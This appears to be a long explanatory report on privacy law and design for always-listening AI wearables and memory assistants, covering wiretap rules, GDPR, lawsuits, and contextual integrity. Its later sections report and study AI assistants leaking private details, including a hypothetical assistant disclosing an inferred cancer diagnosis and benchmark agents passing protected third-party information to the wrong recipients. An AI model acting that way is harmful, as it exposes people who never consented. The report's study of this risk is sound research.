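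**Indicator lights.** Only 41 percent of the bystanders and 35 percent of the wearers thought the small lights on current glasses were sufficient. Many said the lights are easy to miss, invisible in bright surroundings, meaningless to people who don't know the product, or easy to cover. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a study in which 15 wearers described similar problems with glare, distance and crowds. Some wearers may prefer a light that nobody notices. *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025), an analysis of YouTube videos about such devices, quotes a user who liked how "sneaky" the glasses were, because a fiancée who disliked phone photographs did not notice them. Siri Recap gives people nearby no signal.

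Sound alerts were the most popular addition in Wang and colleagues' survey, supported by 72 percent of bystanders and 59 percent of wearers. Some interviewees were less keen once they imagined a loud announcement while taking a photograph. Live Rewind plays a chime even when the watch is on silent, but Cox found that people in conversation sometimes could not hear it. An all-day recorder would also have to repeat its alert whenever someone new came within range. *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025) argues for signals that reach more than one sense, because bystanders may be distracted or unable to notice a light. Such signals would improve notice but would not let bystanders refuse, a concern one glasses user raised with Wang and colleagues.

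**On-device processing.** Keeping raw sound or video on the device protects it from the maker's staff and from anyone who breaks into the maker's servers. In March 2026, contractors in Nairobi said they had been given hours of raw footage from Meta's live mode to review, some of it showing people in bathrooms or having sex. Apple's isolated chip should prevent a similar review of audio from the watch, but it does not protect bystanders from the wearer, who receives the summary. Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Whittaker (*Watch what you say*, 2026) that Apple's approach largely protects its customers' data and does little for anyone else.

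A short retention period limits how long a careless remark can cause trouble, but with Siri Recap the wearer chooses the period and can override it by saving the summary. Bystanders can't ask for deletion if they don't know that a summary exists. Deleting the audio at once also removes the evidence that could correct a mistake. Bot Mutiny reports that Cox's partner considered the summary of the therapy session inaccurate. Nobody could check the summary because the audio had been deleted.

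**Place-based limits.** Automatic shut-off in sensitive places received the highest privacy ratings of the twelve protections, 6.8 from the design researchers and 6.0 from the glasses users. Many places already have a similar rule. In Six Colors' *Should your Apple Watch always be listening?* (2026), Glenn Fleishman writes that his gym has signs forbidding live streaming and asking members to keep others out of their recordings. Siri Recap can switch off by location, but the wearer, not the gym, chooses the locations. Automatic limits also have technical problems, since satellite positioning cannot tell one floor of a building from another. Location is also an imperfect guide to sensitivity, because a rule that allows recording at home would cover a therapy session there as well as a discussion about dinner.

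Opt-out signals give bystanders a way to refuse recording. *BLINDSPOT* (2025) tested three for cameras: a hand gesture that works quickly at short range, a light beacon suited to indoor use, and a radio tag that is reliable and discreet but slower. A watch without a camera could not detect the gesture. It might detect a radio tag, but only if its maker had built in support for one.

Opt-out signals also require effort from the person who did not choose the device. None of the glasses users in Wang and colleagues' interviews selected gestures for public spaces, and one objected that gestures shift the burden to the victim. A system that sends permission requests to bystanders' phones scored 5.8 for privacy among the users but 2.6 for convenience. One user said that a visitor at a busy tourist site might have to ask a hundred people and would miss the photograph.

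Someone who makes no signal may not know that a device is recording, so not refusing cannot count as consent. The gesture system that Wang and colleagues evaluated also recognises a thumbs-up as agreement. If a device kept recordings only of people who gave that sign, making no signal would count as refusal, and the wearer would have to ask for consent. The device would still need to process everyone briefly to look for the sign, and in a crowd it would keep recordings of almost nobody.

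## When does the law require the consent of people being recorded?

In most of the United States, people may secretly record any conversation they take part in. The federal Wiretap Act of 1968 forbids intentionally intercepting a conversation with a device unless one party consents, and that party can be the person recording. The act protects face-to-face speech only if the speakers reasonably expect that nobody is intercepting it, so it does not stop anyone from recording a shouted argument on a bus.

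*The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) explains that one party's consent is not enough if the purpose of the recording is to commit a separate crime or civil wrong, such as blackmailing a business partner. The one-party consent exception also doesn't cover someone wearing a recording device who is not in the conversation. When Cox sat typing in the café and his watch summarised other customers' talk, none of them had agreed to it, so under the one-party rule they have a stronger claim than a friend talking with him would.

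### Where everyone must agree

States may be stricter than federal law. Lists of the states that require everyone's consent usually have ten to thirteen names, and they differ because some of the statutes are hard to classify. California, Florida, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Montana, New Hampshire, Pennsylvania and Washington appear on nearly all of them. Nevada requires everyone's consent for telephone calls but not for conversations in person. Oregon lets a caller record without the other person's consent but normally requires anyone who records a conversation in person to tell the others. Delaware has two statutes that contradict each other. Michigan's law appears to require everyone's consent, but a state appeals court held in 1982 that participants may record. A listening watch mostly picks up conversations in person, so the stricter state rules that apply to it are those of the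 nine states listed first, Oregon, and perhaps Delaware.

The law in these states often accepts silence as consent, but only from people who know that a device is recording. In Washington, a person obtains consent by announcing that she is about to record, provided the recording includes the announcement. Massachusetts forbids secret recording, so someone who knows about the device and keeps talking has little basis for a complaint.

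California law requires consent to record a conversation if it is confidential. *SB 1130* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for the state's legislators, describes a communication as confidential if the circumstances reasonably indicate that a party wants to keep it among those present. It is not confidential if the parties "may reasonably expect that the communication may be overheard or recorded". The state's Supreme Court held in *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002) that the content need not be secret, as long as a party reasonably expects nobody to be listening in or recording.

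This test treats being overheard and being recorded as the same risk, though their consequences are very different. A customer who overhears a remark about someone's girlfriend will probably forget it by the evening, whereas a summary can be saved and searched. The committee's analysis cites the privacy scholar Daniel Solove, who similarly argues that people in public rely on obscurity, meaning that others could listen but aren't paying attention. The test could also protect people less as listening devices spread, because it becomes less reasonable to expect not to be recorded once everyone knows that many of the watches in a café may be recording or summarizing conversations. Massachusetts largely avoids this problem because its ban on secret recording does not depend on an expectation of privacy.

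Silent video is mostly outside these laws because it captures no words. In *United States v. Torres* (1984), a federal appeals court held that the Wiretap Act did not cover silent television surveillance, even though the cameras were inside private premises. Other laws cover the worst cases. California, for example, makes it a crime to secretly film people while they are undressed in places such as bathrooms and changing rooms, but only if the camera is concealed. Consumer Reports, a consumer group, told the committee that it was unclear whether this law covers smart glasses, which are usually in plain view. If the glasses also record sound, the ordinary rules on recording conversations apply to the audio.

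### Voiceprints and faces

Illinois has a separate law for measurements of the body, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans, and scans of hand or face geometry. Before a private company collects any of these, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly. A written release is much closer to real consent than an announcement is, but no shop or café could realistically obtain one for every device people bring in.

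Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) does not cover ordinary photographs, and a voice recording is not automatically a voiceprint. That distinction is at issue in a California federal court, where an Illinois woman accuses Meta of collecting voiceprints. Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* reports that the judge let the case continue because it was still in dispute whether Meta had obtained her recordings in a way that could identify her. Suits against Fireflies.ai, which makes a note-taker for online meetings, are also based on the act, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies*.

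The act gives makers a reason to build assistants that do not recognise voices at all, such as Siri Recap. It also creates a problem for assistants like CONCORD that keep only their owner's voice, because a court might treat even a brief analysis of a stranger's voice as collecting a voiceprint.

### Is the software a party to the conversation?

An AI note-taker is harder to classify than a tape recorder, which is a tool of the person using it, because the company running the note-taker may keep the conversation and use it to improve its own products. The classification matters less under federal law, where one participant's consent can also cover a third party's recording. But California forbids a third party to read a communication in transit without everyone's consent, so a case there can depend on whether the software company is a third party or an extension of its customer.

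Judges have used two tests to decide whether the company is its customer's tool or a third party. Under the extension test, it is a tool unless it uses the data for its own purposes. Under the capability test, it is a third party if it could use the data that way, even if it doesn't. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) describes a ruling that adopted the capability test. That test favours the people recorded, because they can rarely find out what a company did with their words but may be able to show from its privacy policy what it could do.

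The leading case on note-takers began in August 2025 as *Brewer v. Otter.ai*. Justin Brewer, a Californian, alleged that Otter's transcription tool joins online meetings as a third party and records people without sufficient consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Otter.ai Sued Under Wiretap Laws Over Meeting Transcription Tool* (2025). His case is now part of a consolidated class action. In August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee allowed the main claims to proceed under the federal Wiretap Act, California's privacy law and the Illinois biometric act, as reported in MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). Otter had argued that it only served the account holder. The judge found it plausible that Otter kept conversations and used them to develop its own models, so the plaintiffs could argue that it was an eavesdropper, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims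 Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026).

The judge dismissed the computer-hacking claims but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. She also found that several plaintiffs had not adequately alleged a reasonable expectation of privacy. In her ruling she assumed the allegations were true, so Otter can still win if the evidence contradicts them.

Otter's account holder had agreed to the recording, so the federal claim must overcome the rule that one party's consent is enough. According to the law firm MoFo, the plaintiffs rely on the exception for recordings made to further a crime or civil wrong. The argument's weakness is that the wrong must be separate from the recording itself. The exception may apply if training a model on the conversation is a further wrong. But if the training claim only redescribes recording without everyone's consent, applying the exception would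 turn the federal one-party rule into an all-party rule wherever state law is stricter.

*Chamberlain v. Granola*, filed in July 2026, raises the same argument about a product that works more like a watch. Granola captures sound from the user's own microphone and speakers instead of sending a visible bot into the meeting. Bleicher and Landis report that the complaint accuses the company of marketing this invisibility as a feature. Granola notifies other participants only if the customer turns notices on. On some plans, it allegedly uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models unless the customer opts out, which participants without an account cannot do.

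In January 2026, a federal judge in Illinois dismissed one such case, *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, in which a caller complained that the phone company RingCentral had used AI to transcribe calls to dental clinics. The judge applied the Wiretap Act's exception for the ordinary course of business. According to Inside Class Actions, the court considered using call data to refine the AI at least incidental to providing the phone service. Using conversations to improve its product therefore did not hurt RingCentral's defense, although the same practice helped the plaintiffs suing Otter. The difference may be partly because Lisota sued only under federal law, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes.

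In *Thele v. Google*, users complained that Google had turned on Gemini features in Gmail, Chat and Meet by default. A judge dismissed the complaint in July 2026 because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini actually accessed or explained how they had been harmed. They have since amended the complaint. People affected by a system that works in the background will often struggle to prove such access or harm, since only the company has the records.

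In *Bartone v. Meta*, filed in March 2026, buyers of Meta's glasses argue that the company's advertising led them to expect more privacy. They sued after reports that contractors had reviewed intimate footage. Such a claim can compensate owners for a misleading promise, but it doesn't help the people they filmed, because Meta made no promises to them.

### The European approach

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when someone processes information about an identifiable person, whether or not there is a conversation, so it covers silent video and written summaries as well as sound. Whoever decides why and how to process the information, called the controller, needs one of six lawful bases, one of which is consent. Another is a legitimate interest, but the controller must show that the processing is necessary for that interest and that the other person's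 interests do not outweigh it. Information about health and certain other sensitive matters needs a further justification, such as explicit consent. The controller must normally also tell people what it is doing with their data.

These rules do not bind a private individual engaged in a "purely personal or household activity". Someone who writes about a lunch in her diary, for example, does not need a lawful basis. A watch's wearer could argue that the exemption also covers her use of Siri Recap, because it keeps a diary for her.

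The main authority against that argument is *Ryneš*, decided by the EU's Court of Justice in 2014. After several attacks on his family and home, František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, mounted a camera under the eaves. It recorded his own entrance, the public footpath and the entrance of the house opposite. The recordings helped the police identify two suspects, one of whom challenged their legality. The court held that the exemption did not apply, because the camera covered a public space and was therefore directed outwards from the private setting of the household. It added that Ryneš's wish to protect his property and family could still count as a legitimate interest, so the recording was not unlawful merely because it fell outside the exemption, but Ryneš had to justify it.

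A watch on an all-day setting resembles the camera because it records continuously in public places. But it also resembles a diary, because it moves with its wearer, keeps text for a few days and mostly records her own life. The court has not decided such a case. The exemption is much harder to claim if the wearer uses the summaries at work or publishes them, since neither use is purely personal.

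The customer's household exemption does not cover the maker. Under the GDPR's preamble, the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing. If the maker only follows the customer's instructions, it is a processor, with duties such as keeping the data secure. If it uses recordings for its own purposes, such as training a model, it becomes a controller and needs its own lawful basis for processing the voice of each person recorded. The maker and the customer can also share responsibility. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the Court of Justice held that a shop which put Facebook's "Like" button on its website was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. By analogy, a wearer outside the household exemption could share responsibility with the maker for switching on a cloud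 assistant in a café, while the maker alone would be responsible for any later training.

In 2021, the Irish and Italian regulators questioned whether the small light on Facebook's first Ray-Ban glasses effectively warned people that they were being recorded. The Irish regulator asked Facebook to demonstrate that it did.

### New American laws for wearables

California came close to regulating wearables in 2026. Senate Bill 1130, by Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, passed the Assembly by 57 votes to 14 and the Senate by 29 to 10. Its final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1130* (2026), contained three main prohibitions:

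- Nobody could use a wearable device to capture another person's sound or image without explicit consent in any part of a shop or office where that person reasonably expected privacy.
- From 2028, nobody could make or sell a wearable recorder without a light, sound or other indicator prominent enough to alert a reasonable person nearby.
- Nobody could disable such an indicator, or sell technology meant mainly for doing so.

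Under the bill, recording without consent or disabling an indicator could have brought up to a year in jail and a $1,500 fine. Hearing aids and other assistive technology were exempt.

A coalition of business groups led by the trade association TechNet objected that the definition of a wearable recorder was too broad and that "a reasonable expectation of privacy" was too vague. The coalition asked what would happen if a patient filmed a card game in a doctor's waiting room and caught another patient in the background. It also warned that restaurants could face liability for staff headsets, and that makers could be sued for what their customers did. The legislature addressed several of these objections in the final version, which excluded work headsets and ordinary headphones, protected makers from liability for wearers' recordings, and barred private lawsuits over them.

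Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September. Sataua (2026) reports in *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules* that he accepted that invasive uses of the technology "demand a legislative response", but argued that the bill could cover smartwatches and other everyday devices and that existing law already forbade much of the conduct. Overrides are rare, although the bill passed both houses with more than the two-thirds majority an override requires. Reyes has not said whether she will try again.

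The bill would have restricted a listening watch less than the governor's objection suggests. It defined "capture" as collecting sound or video and then storing it or transmitting it to someone else, and it excluded temporary processing. Siri Recap deletes the audio and sends only condensed text to Apple. A court could well have decided that Siri Recap captured nothing under the bill, even though the wearer ended up with an account of what a stranger said.

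Louisiana did pass a law. The bill originally required the consent of all parties, according to Louisiana Illuminator's *Rise of ‘manfluencers’ leads Louisiana to propose update* (2026), but legislators reduced this to a duty to notify. The final act, Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 410* (2026), requires a participant who uses recording glasses in a direct conversation to tell everyone taking part. It expressly covers transcription, which the Californian bill did not. But it applies only to eyewear, and it exempts recordings in the wearer's own home, vehicle or workplace, and background capture in public places. A person who sues must prove actual damage from both the recording and its dissemination, so someone whose words stay in the wearer's private notes has no remedy under the act.

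In October, a Pennsylvania House committee advanced a bill that would require visible indicators and ban devices from using biometric data to identify non-users.

At least one state is reviewing the Apple Watch features under its existing law. New Hampshire's Department of Justice told Cox that it had been in contact with Apple as part of its review. The Illinois attorney general's office invited affected consumers to file complaints, and California's did not respond. AppleInsider's *Apple Watch owners face a legal gray area when using Audio Intelligence* (2026) points out that, for now, the watch's owner is responsible for obeying state recording laws. She would have to know which state's rule applies each time she travels, and the watch does not adjust to it.

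### Should devices have to make themselves noticed?

The indicator in SB 1130 resembles an older proposal. In *Wearable AI, Bystander Notice, and the Question of Privacy Frictions*, Takhshid (2024) argues that regulators should require "privacy frictions" in wearables that record sound or video, meaning noticeable, tangible steps that alert people to the device and let them make an informed choice. She starts from the failure of the "I agree" box. People don't read the notice behind it, often can't understand it, and may have no real alternative to accepting, and bystanders never see the box.

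Takhshid accepts that a wearer may be unable to ask everyone for consent. The friction would therefore serve as notice combined with presumed consent, by which she means consent inferred from someone who was warned and could have objected. This is stronger than guessing what an unaware person would want. It also fits laws like Washington's, where an announcement can be enough.

Consent cannot be inferred when the person cannot easily leave or object. A barista who hears a chime at the counter still has to serve the customer. Takhshid's own criticism of the "I agree" box, that people often lack a real choice, also applies to the barista.

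It is also unclear whom the device would have to warn. Takhshid limits her proposal to people the device directly interacts with or seeks information about, and excludes anyone it picks up incidentally. That distinction works for a camera that someone points, but a watch on an all-day setting isn't pointed at anyone and may still summarise a conversation at the next table. Treating the people there as incidental would exclude the case where a warning is most needed, while treating them as targets would require the watch to alert everyone in the room.

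Frictions have drawbacks for users too, as Takhshid concedes. A device that repeatedly announces itself is tiresome, and for someone who relies on it because of a disability, each announcement may reveal the disability to strangers. In the United States, makers could also object that requiring frictions restricts free speech. Takhshid points to scholars who argue that courts should treat such requirements like rules on the time, place and manner of speech, which the government can justify more easily than a ban on content.

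### One café in three jurisdictions

Suppose a customer's watch is running Siri Recap while she chats with a barista about a video game. She then sits down and reads. At the next table, a man quietly tells a friend about his treatment for depression, and the watch summarises that as well.

Louisiana follows the one-party rule, so the customer may record her chat with the barista. The new notice law doesn't apply, because she is wearing a watch rather than glasses. She is not a party to the friends' conversation, and neither of them has consented. Her best defence for recording them is that people talking in a café have no justified expectation that nobody will pick up their words. That defence is weaker if they were speaking quietly. She could also argue that she didn't mean to intercept them, since the act covers only intentional interception.

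In California, the chat at the counter is probably not confidential if a queue of people could hear it, so the customer does not need the barista's consent. The friends' conversation may well be confidential if they kept their voices down, in which case she needed the consent of both. She may be liable even if the audio is deleted, because the law forbids eavesdropping with a device as well as recording. Her intention matters too. The state's Supreme Court held in 1969 that switching on a recorder that happens to catch a confidential conversation does not establish intent, but that being substantially certain it will catch one does. On her first day with the watch, she could plausibly say that she did not expect this, but that would be harder to argue after a week of reading summaries of other people's conversations. Each friend could claim $5,000, or three times his actual loss if that is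 more.

**Germany.** The customer would argue that her notes are a purely personal activity. If a court accepts this, the GDPR does not bind her, though it still binds Apple for what it does with the condensed text. If the court follows *Ryneš* and rejects her argument, she needs a lawful basis. She might justify a short note of her chat with the barista as a legitimate interest. She could hardly justify the note about depression if the friend is identifiable, because health information needs a further justification and he has not given explicit consent. Section 201 of the German Criminal Code also makes it an offence to record someone's privately spoken words without authority, or to listen in on them with a device. A prosecutor would have to show that words audible at the next table were private, and that the offence covers a watch that turns speech into text and deletes the sound. The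 friend could complain to a data protection authority without proving loss, but he would first have to learn that the summary exists.

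## What may an assistant infer and remember from what it observes?

Recording laws mostly govern how an assistant obtains people's words and rarely limit what it may infer from them, although an inference can reveal far more than any single remark.

Suppose Tom is staying with his sister Leah, who has an always-on assistant. He has marked "need the car, 9 to 1" on their shared calendar for every third Tuesday. He asked Leah to collect a medicine, so the pharmacy emailed her a receipt for an anti-nausea drug. He also told his manager, on a phone call in Leah's kitchen, that he would be tired for a few days "after each one", and he knew that Leah's watch was taking notes. Tom did not mind the assistant having any of these details. Together they suggest that he is having chemotherapy, which he has not told his family. Leah then asks the assistant to tell their aunt that Tom will miss lunch on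 Tuesday, and it writes that he has chemotherapy that day.

Tom's agreement to the three details does not extend to the diagnosis. He judged each detail by what it revealed on its own, and he couldn't judge the combination because he didn't know what other information the assistant had. Leah could not agree on his behalf either. The diagnosis may also be wrong, since doctors prescribe the same drug after surgery. If so, the assistant has told the aunt something false about Tom that nobody had said.

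People combined details like this long before computers. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) retells a story by the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest mentions at a party that the first person who ever confessed to him admitted to a murder. Another man greets the priest and says that he was the first person to confess to the priest. A guest who hears both remarks can work out that this man confessed to murder, which neither remark reveals on its own.

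### Contextual integrity

Under Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting it came from, such as a family, a clinic or a workplace. For example, a patient gives up no privacy by describing her symptoms to a doctor, but she could fairly complain if the doctor passed them on to her employer.

To compare a flow with a norm, one has to specify five things: whom the information is about (the subject), who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it passes. Consent is one possible term. Others include confidentiality, a legal duty and a judge's warrant. Tom's case looks like this:

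| | Subject | Sender | Recipient | Type of information | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar entry | Tom | Tom | Leah | When he needs the car | So that she can plan around him |
| Receipt | Tom | Pharmacy | Leah | A purchase | So that she can collect it |
| Phone call | Tom | Tom | His manager, with Leah's watch in range | How he will feel at work | To arrange his work |
| Message | Tom | Leah's assistant | Their aunt | A diagnosis | None that Tom accepted |

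Families commonly let the person who is ill decide when to share the news, so the message breaks a norm. For Nissenbaum, this creates a presumption against the new flow of information. Because many new flows do good, a second step can overturn that presumption by weighing the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. In medicine, patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away, which can endanger other people's health as well as their own. Similarly, Tom may stop asking for help if asking Leah to collect a prescription might end up informing his aunt.

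The theory also helps determine which norms should govern a conclusion drawn from data. Nissenbaum imagines a medical insurer that acquires a fitness-tracking company's records and uses people's weight, habits and step counts to predict their heart conditions. She argues that the norms for medical information still apply to the prediction, however the insurer arrived at it. Companies often assume instead that if they hold data properly, they may treat anything they derive from it the same way as the data itself. The medical norms may even justify tighter limits on the raw details. If purchases of vitamins can reveal a pregnancy, a shop may have to handle records of those purchases more carefully.

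The theory is less clear about a conclusion that the assistant acts on but shares with nobody. For example, Leah's assistant might stop suggesting Tom for family trips. Its maker's servers may count as a recipient, but the harm to Tom comes from how the assistant uses the diagnosis. Nissenbaum writes that she is increasingly persuaded by a colleague's proposal to add use as a parameter, which would cover this case.

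### Whose norms, and which setting?

In some families the aunt would expect to hear about Tom's illness and would resent not being told. In *Why You Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, Prégent (2025) argues that contextual integrity gives evaluators no way to settle such disagreements. She cites James Rule's view that even reasonable observers have almost no chance of agreeing on which norm should prevail.

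Prégent's other main objection concerns technology that has no settled norms yet. Nissenbaum once judged web searches by the confidentiality rules of libraries. Prégent replies that norms get their authority from the setting that shaped them, so an evaluator cannot simply apply them in another. The choice of comparison matters a great deal for a household assistant. The assistant could be compared to a secretary, who may know a diagnosis and keep quiet about it, to a diary, which passes nothing on, or to a relative, who might well tell the aunt. Prégent concludes that the theory can judge socially disruptive technology only in retrospect. By then people may have grown used to it. The legal scholar Lisa Austin has warned that a theory that uses existing norms as its benchmark cannot explain what is wrong with surveillance that everyone has come to expect.

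Nissenbaum accepts that some practices have no useful precedent. For these, she says an evaluator can map the flow of information and then directly consider the interests, values and purposes at stake. This removes the need for a comparison, but it relies on the judgements people disagree about most. The objections are therefore stronger for new practices than for familiar ones. Telling an aunt about a nephew's cancer is an old kind of disclosure, with fairly settled norms whoever writes the message. Keeping an inferred diagnosis in a machine's memory for years is new, and there the theory mostly helps evaluators ask the right questions.

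### European limits on reuse and inference

European law restricts reuse more directly. Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, an organisation must collect personal data for specific, stated purposes and may not use it in ways incompatible with them. To judge compatibility, it must consider how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect the person, and what safeguards exist. Consent or a specific law can permit an incompatible use.

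If an assistant's maker processes conversations to produce summaries, letting the user search those summaries is probably compatible with that purpose, but building health profiles for advertisers from them is not. The principle is meant to prevent scope creep, where a system comes to record, infer or do more than people agreed to. It works poorly if the stated purpose is as broad as "helping you with your life", since almost any inference would fit. The principle also may not bind Leah herself if her use counts as purely personal.

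Sensitive conclusions get extra protection under EU law. In case C-184/20 (2022), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law under which officials' declarations of private interests were published online, including their partners' names, which can reveal sexual orientation. The court held that data that reveals a sensitive fact only through comparison or deduction falls under the same strict rules as data that includes the fact explicitly. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that the details customers enter when ordering medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even if it is only probable that the customer intends to take the medicine. Tom's receipt may therefore be health data even if no one combines it with other information.

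Taken literally, this reasoning covers a large part of any mailbox, because restaurant bookings can suggest a person's religion and donations can suggest their politics. A maker would then need explicit consent, or another special justification, for much of what its assistant reads about people who have never heard of it.

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a more targeted rule in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They argued that data protection law gives people much less control over conclusions about them than over the data they supply. Under their proposal, an inference is high-risk if it is hard to verify and either invasive or damaging to reputation. An organisation that draws one would have to show in advance that the data is an acceptable basis for the inference, that the inference is relevant to the purpose, and that the method is reliable. The person could also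 challenge the result afterwards. The message to Tom's aunt would fail on relevance, because telling her that Tom can't come on Tuesday doesn't require a diagnosis.

### Do models keep information in its setting?

Several research groups have turned contextual integrity into tests for language models. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) gave models the stored memories of ten invented people, with about 147 personal details each, and asked for messages to recipients such as a landlord, a bank or an emergency room. The same detail could be necessary in one message and improper in another. GPT-5 labelled the details from the standpoint of people with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy, and the researchers scored only the cases where all three labels agreed. The results therefore concern violations that are fairly clear, at least in GPT-5's judgment.

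Across eight models, the share of details that a model improperly disclosed at least once ranged from 14.8 percent for GPT-4o to 69.1 percent for Qwen-3 32B. These figures cover five attempts at every task, so they are much higher than the chance that any one message discloses a given detail. GPT-5's share was 0.1 percent after one task, 9.6 percent after 40, and 25.1 percent after five attempts at each task. A detail with a 5 percent chance of being disclosed in one attempt has a 23 percent chance of being disclosed at least once in five (1 − 0.95⁵), and an assistant that writes for its owner every day makes far more than five attempts.

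The models often picked the right subject but said too much about it. When Mireshghallah and colleagues told GPT-5 to put privacy first, it disclosed fewer improper details but also left out more necessary ones.

Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones have the same weakness. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 office and personal tasks in simulated versions of applications such as Gmail, Slack and WhatsApp. Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code had the lowest leak rate, revealing a protected detail to someone who should not have had it in 32.5 percent of tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash running in Google's agent software had the highest, at 94.4 percent. The surrounding software matters too, since Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6 percent of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw. The detail often belonged to a third party. In one task a recruiter asked for an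 update on a job candidate, and GPT-6 Astra sent the hiring manager sensitive findings from the candidate's background check.

These rates overstate everyday leakage because the researchers worded the requests to tempt agents into oversharing, and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. The differences between types of information are more informative. On average, the agents leaked 17.1 percent of credit-card details, 76.5 percent of booking details and 84.7 percent of personal preferences. They were best at protecting information that looks sensitive, which Tom's car bookings do not.

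In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested situations like Tom's by writing 288 histories in which several conversations together reveal a sensitive fact that no single conversation contains. In one example, a user mentions the date of an appointment, then a booking code, and later comes across a directory showing that the code stands for a counselling programme. The assistant then gets an ordinary task, such as writing a packing list. Despite an instruction not to volunteer private facts, a small open model stated the whole secret in at least two of three attempts in 5.9 to 13.9 percent of cases, depending on which of six memory systems it used. When it had the complete conversations, the figure was 22.9 percent. Stronger models might be more discreet, but they might also be better at inferring the secret.

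The links between memories mattered as much as their contents. When Yang and colleagues replaced the names and identifiers that linked records but left the service, place and date visible, disclosure fell from 16.4 to 7.7 percent in one memory system and from 15.0 to 1.9 percent in another. A filter that checks each memory for sensitive words would therefore miss much of the risk. Removing the personal details stopped the disclosures, but in one system it cut task completion from 20 to 5 percent. A second model that checked each answer against what the task permitted nearly eliminated disclosure without lowering overall completion.

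Conversations between assistants create more opportunities for leaks. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) extended CIMemories to 4,410 pairings in which two agents talk, and found up to three times as much leakage over six turns as over one. The models that passed on more of the necessary information also leaked more. Variants that reason step by step leaked slightly more than those that don't, but Mireshghallah and colleagues had found the opposite with a larger model, so it is unclear whether reasoning helps. The recipient's rank may also matter. *CI-Work* (2026) tested workplace agents and found violation rates between 15.8 and 50.9 percent, with more leakage when agents wrote to superiors than to subordinates.

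### The case for letting assistants infer

A ban on inference would make most of these products pointless, since no agent could notice, for example, a forgotten invoice. When Yang and colleagues withheld all history from their model, it declined at least part of 53 percent of requests, and its helpfulness score fell by roughly half. Nissenbaum notes that contextual integrity may also support disclosure, such as passing on patients' information to public health officials to contain a disease, even against a patient's wishes.

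An assistant also has to make inferences in order to be discreet. Suppose the aunt is a nurse. If the assistant hasn't worked out what the Tuesdays mean, it could tell her that Tom needs the car every third week and feels ill afterwards, without realizing that she could guess why. Once it understands the pattern, it can write only that he is busy.

Limiting what the assistant does with a conclusion therefore makes more sense than forbidding it to reach one. The assistant could discard the diagnosis after using it to word one message, or store only the practical fact that Tom is unavailable on certain Tuesdays. The weakness is that Tom has to trust a process he cannot see.

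Asking the user for permission can itself disclose private information. If Leah's assistant asks her whether it may mention Tom's chemotherapy, she learns about the chemotherapy from the question. Still, *PrivacyFlow* (2026), a design that checks information flows before an agent carries out its plan, performed better when it could consult the user, though this made the agent somewhat less autonomous.

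### Who controls memories about other people?

Tom generally lacks the control that Leah has over what her assistant remembers. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* describes how ChatGPT's memory can combine material from connected apps with earlier chats. Users can ask what it remembers, delete individual memories or suspend the feature. The organisation also asks what happens to the data of a user's family and employer, who have no such controls.

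The GDPR gives people the right to see, correct and erase data about them, which they exercise against whoever controls the data. If the maker only follows Leah's instructions, it can refer Tom to her, and the household exemption may free her from any duty to respond. If the maker is itself a controller, it has to find the right Tom in Leah's account without revealing her private affairs to him. An index of everyone mentioned in users' memories would make these requests easier to answer, but the maker would then hold a register of people who never signed up for its service.

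Correction works poorly for inferences. To show that he is not having chemotherapy, Tom might have to explain what the drug is really for. A right to have the guess deleted without having to prove it false would serve him better.

Deletion works only if the assistant records where each memory came from. A memory store could be modeled on the permission ledger that Tang and colleagues propose. Each entry would include whom it concerns, which messages or recordings it came from, whether somebody said it or the system inferred it, what it is for and when it expires. Deleting a source would then also delete whatever the system had derived from it. Without that link, Leah could delete the pharmacy receipt and the assistant would still keep the diagnosis it had inferred from it.

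Access to memories needs limits too. In *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues investigate sorting memories into separate domains. Separating health from social plans could keep the diagnosis out of the aunt's message, but it would also stop the assistant from planning a lunch around Tom's treatment. *MemArena* (2026), a benchmark for personal memory assistants, treats the problem as one of permission, where the model must determine who is asking, whose information is involved and where that information may appropriately go. Tom and a visitor should get different answers when they ask about Tom's appointments.

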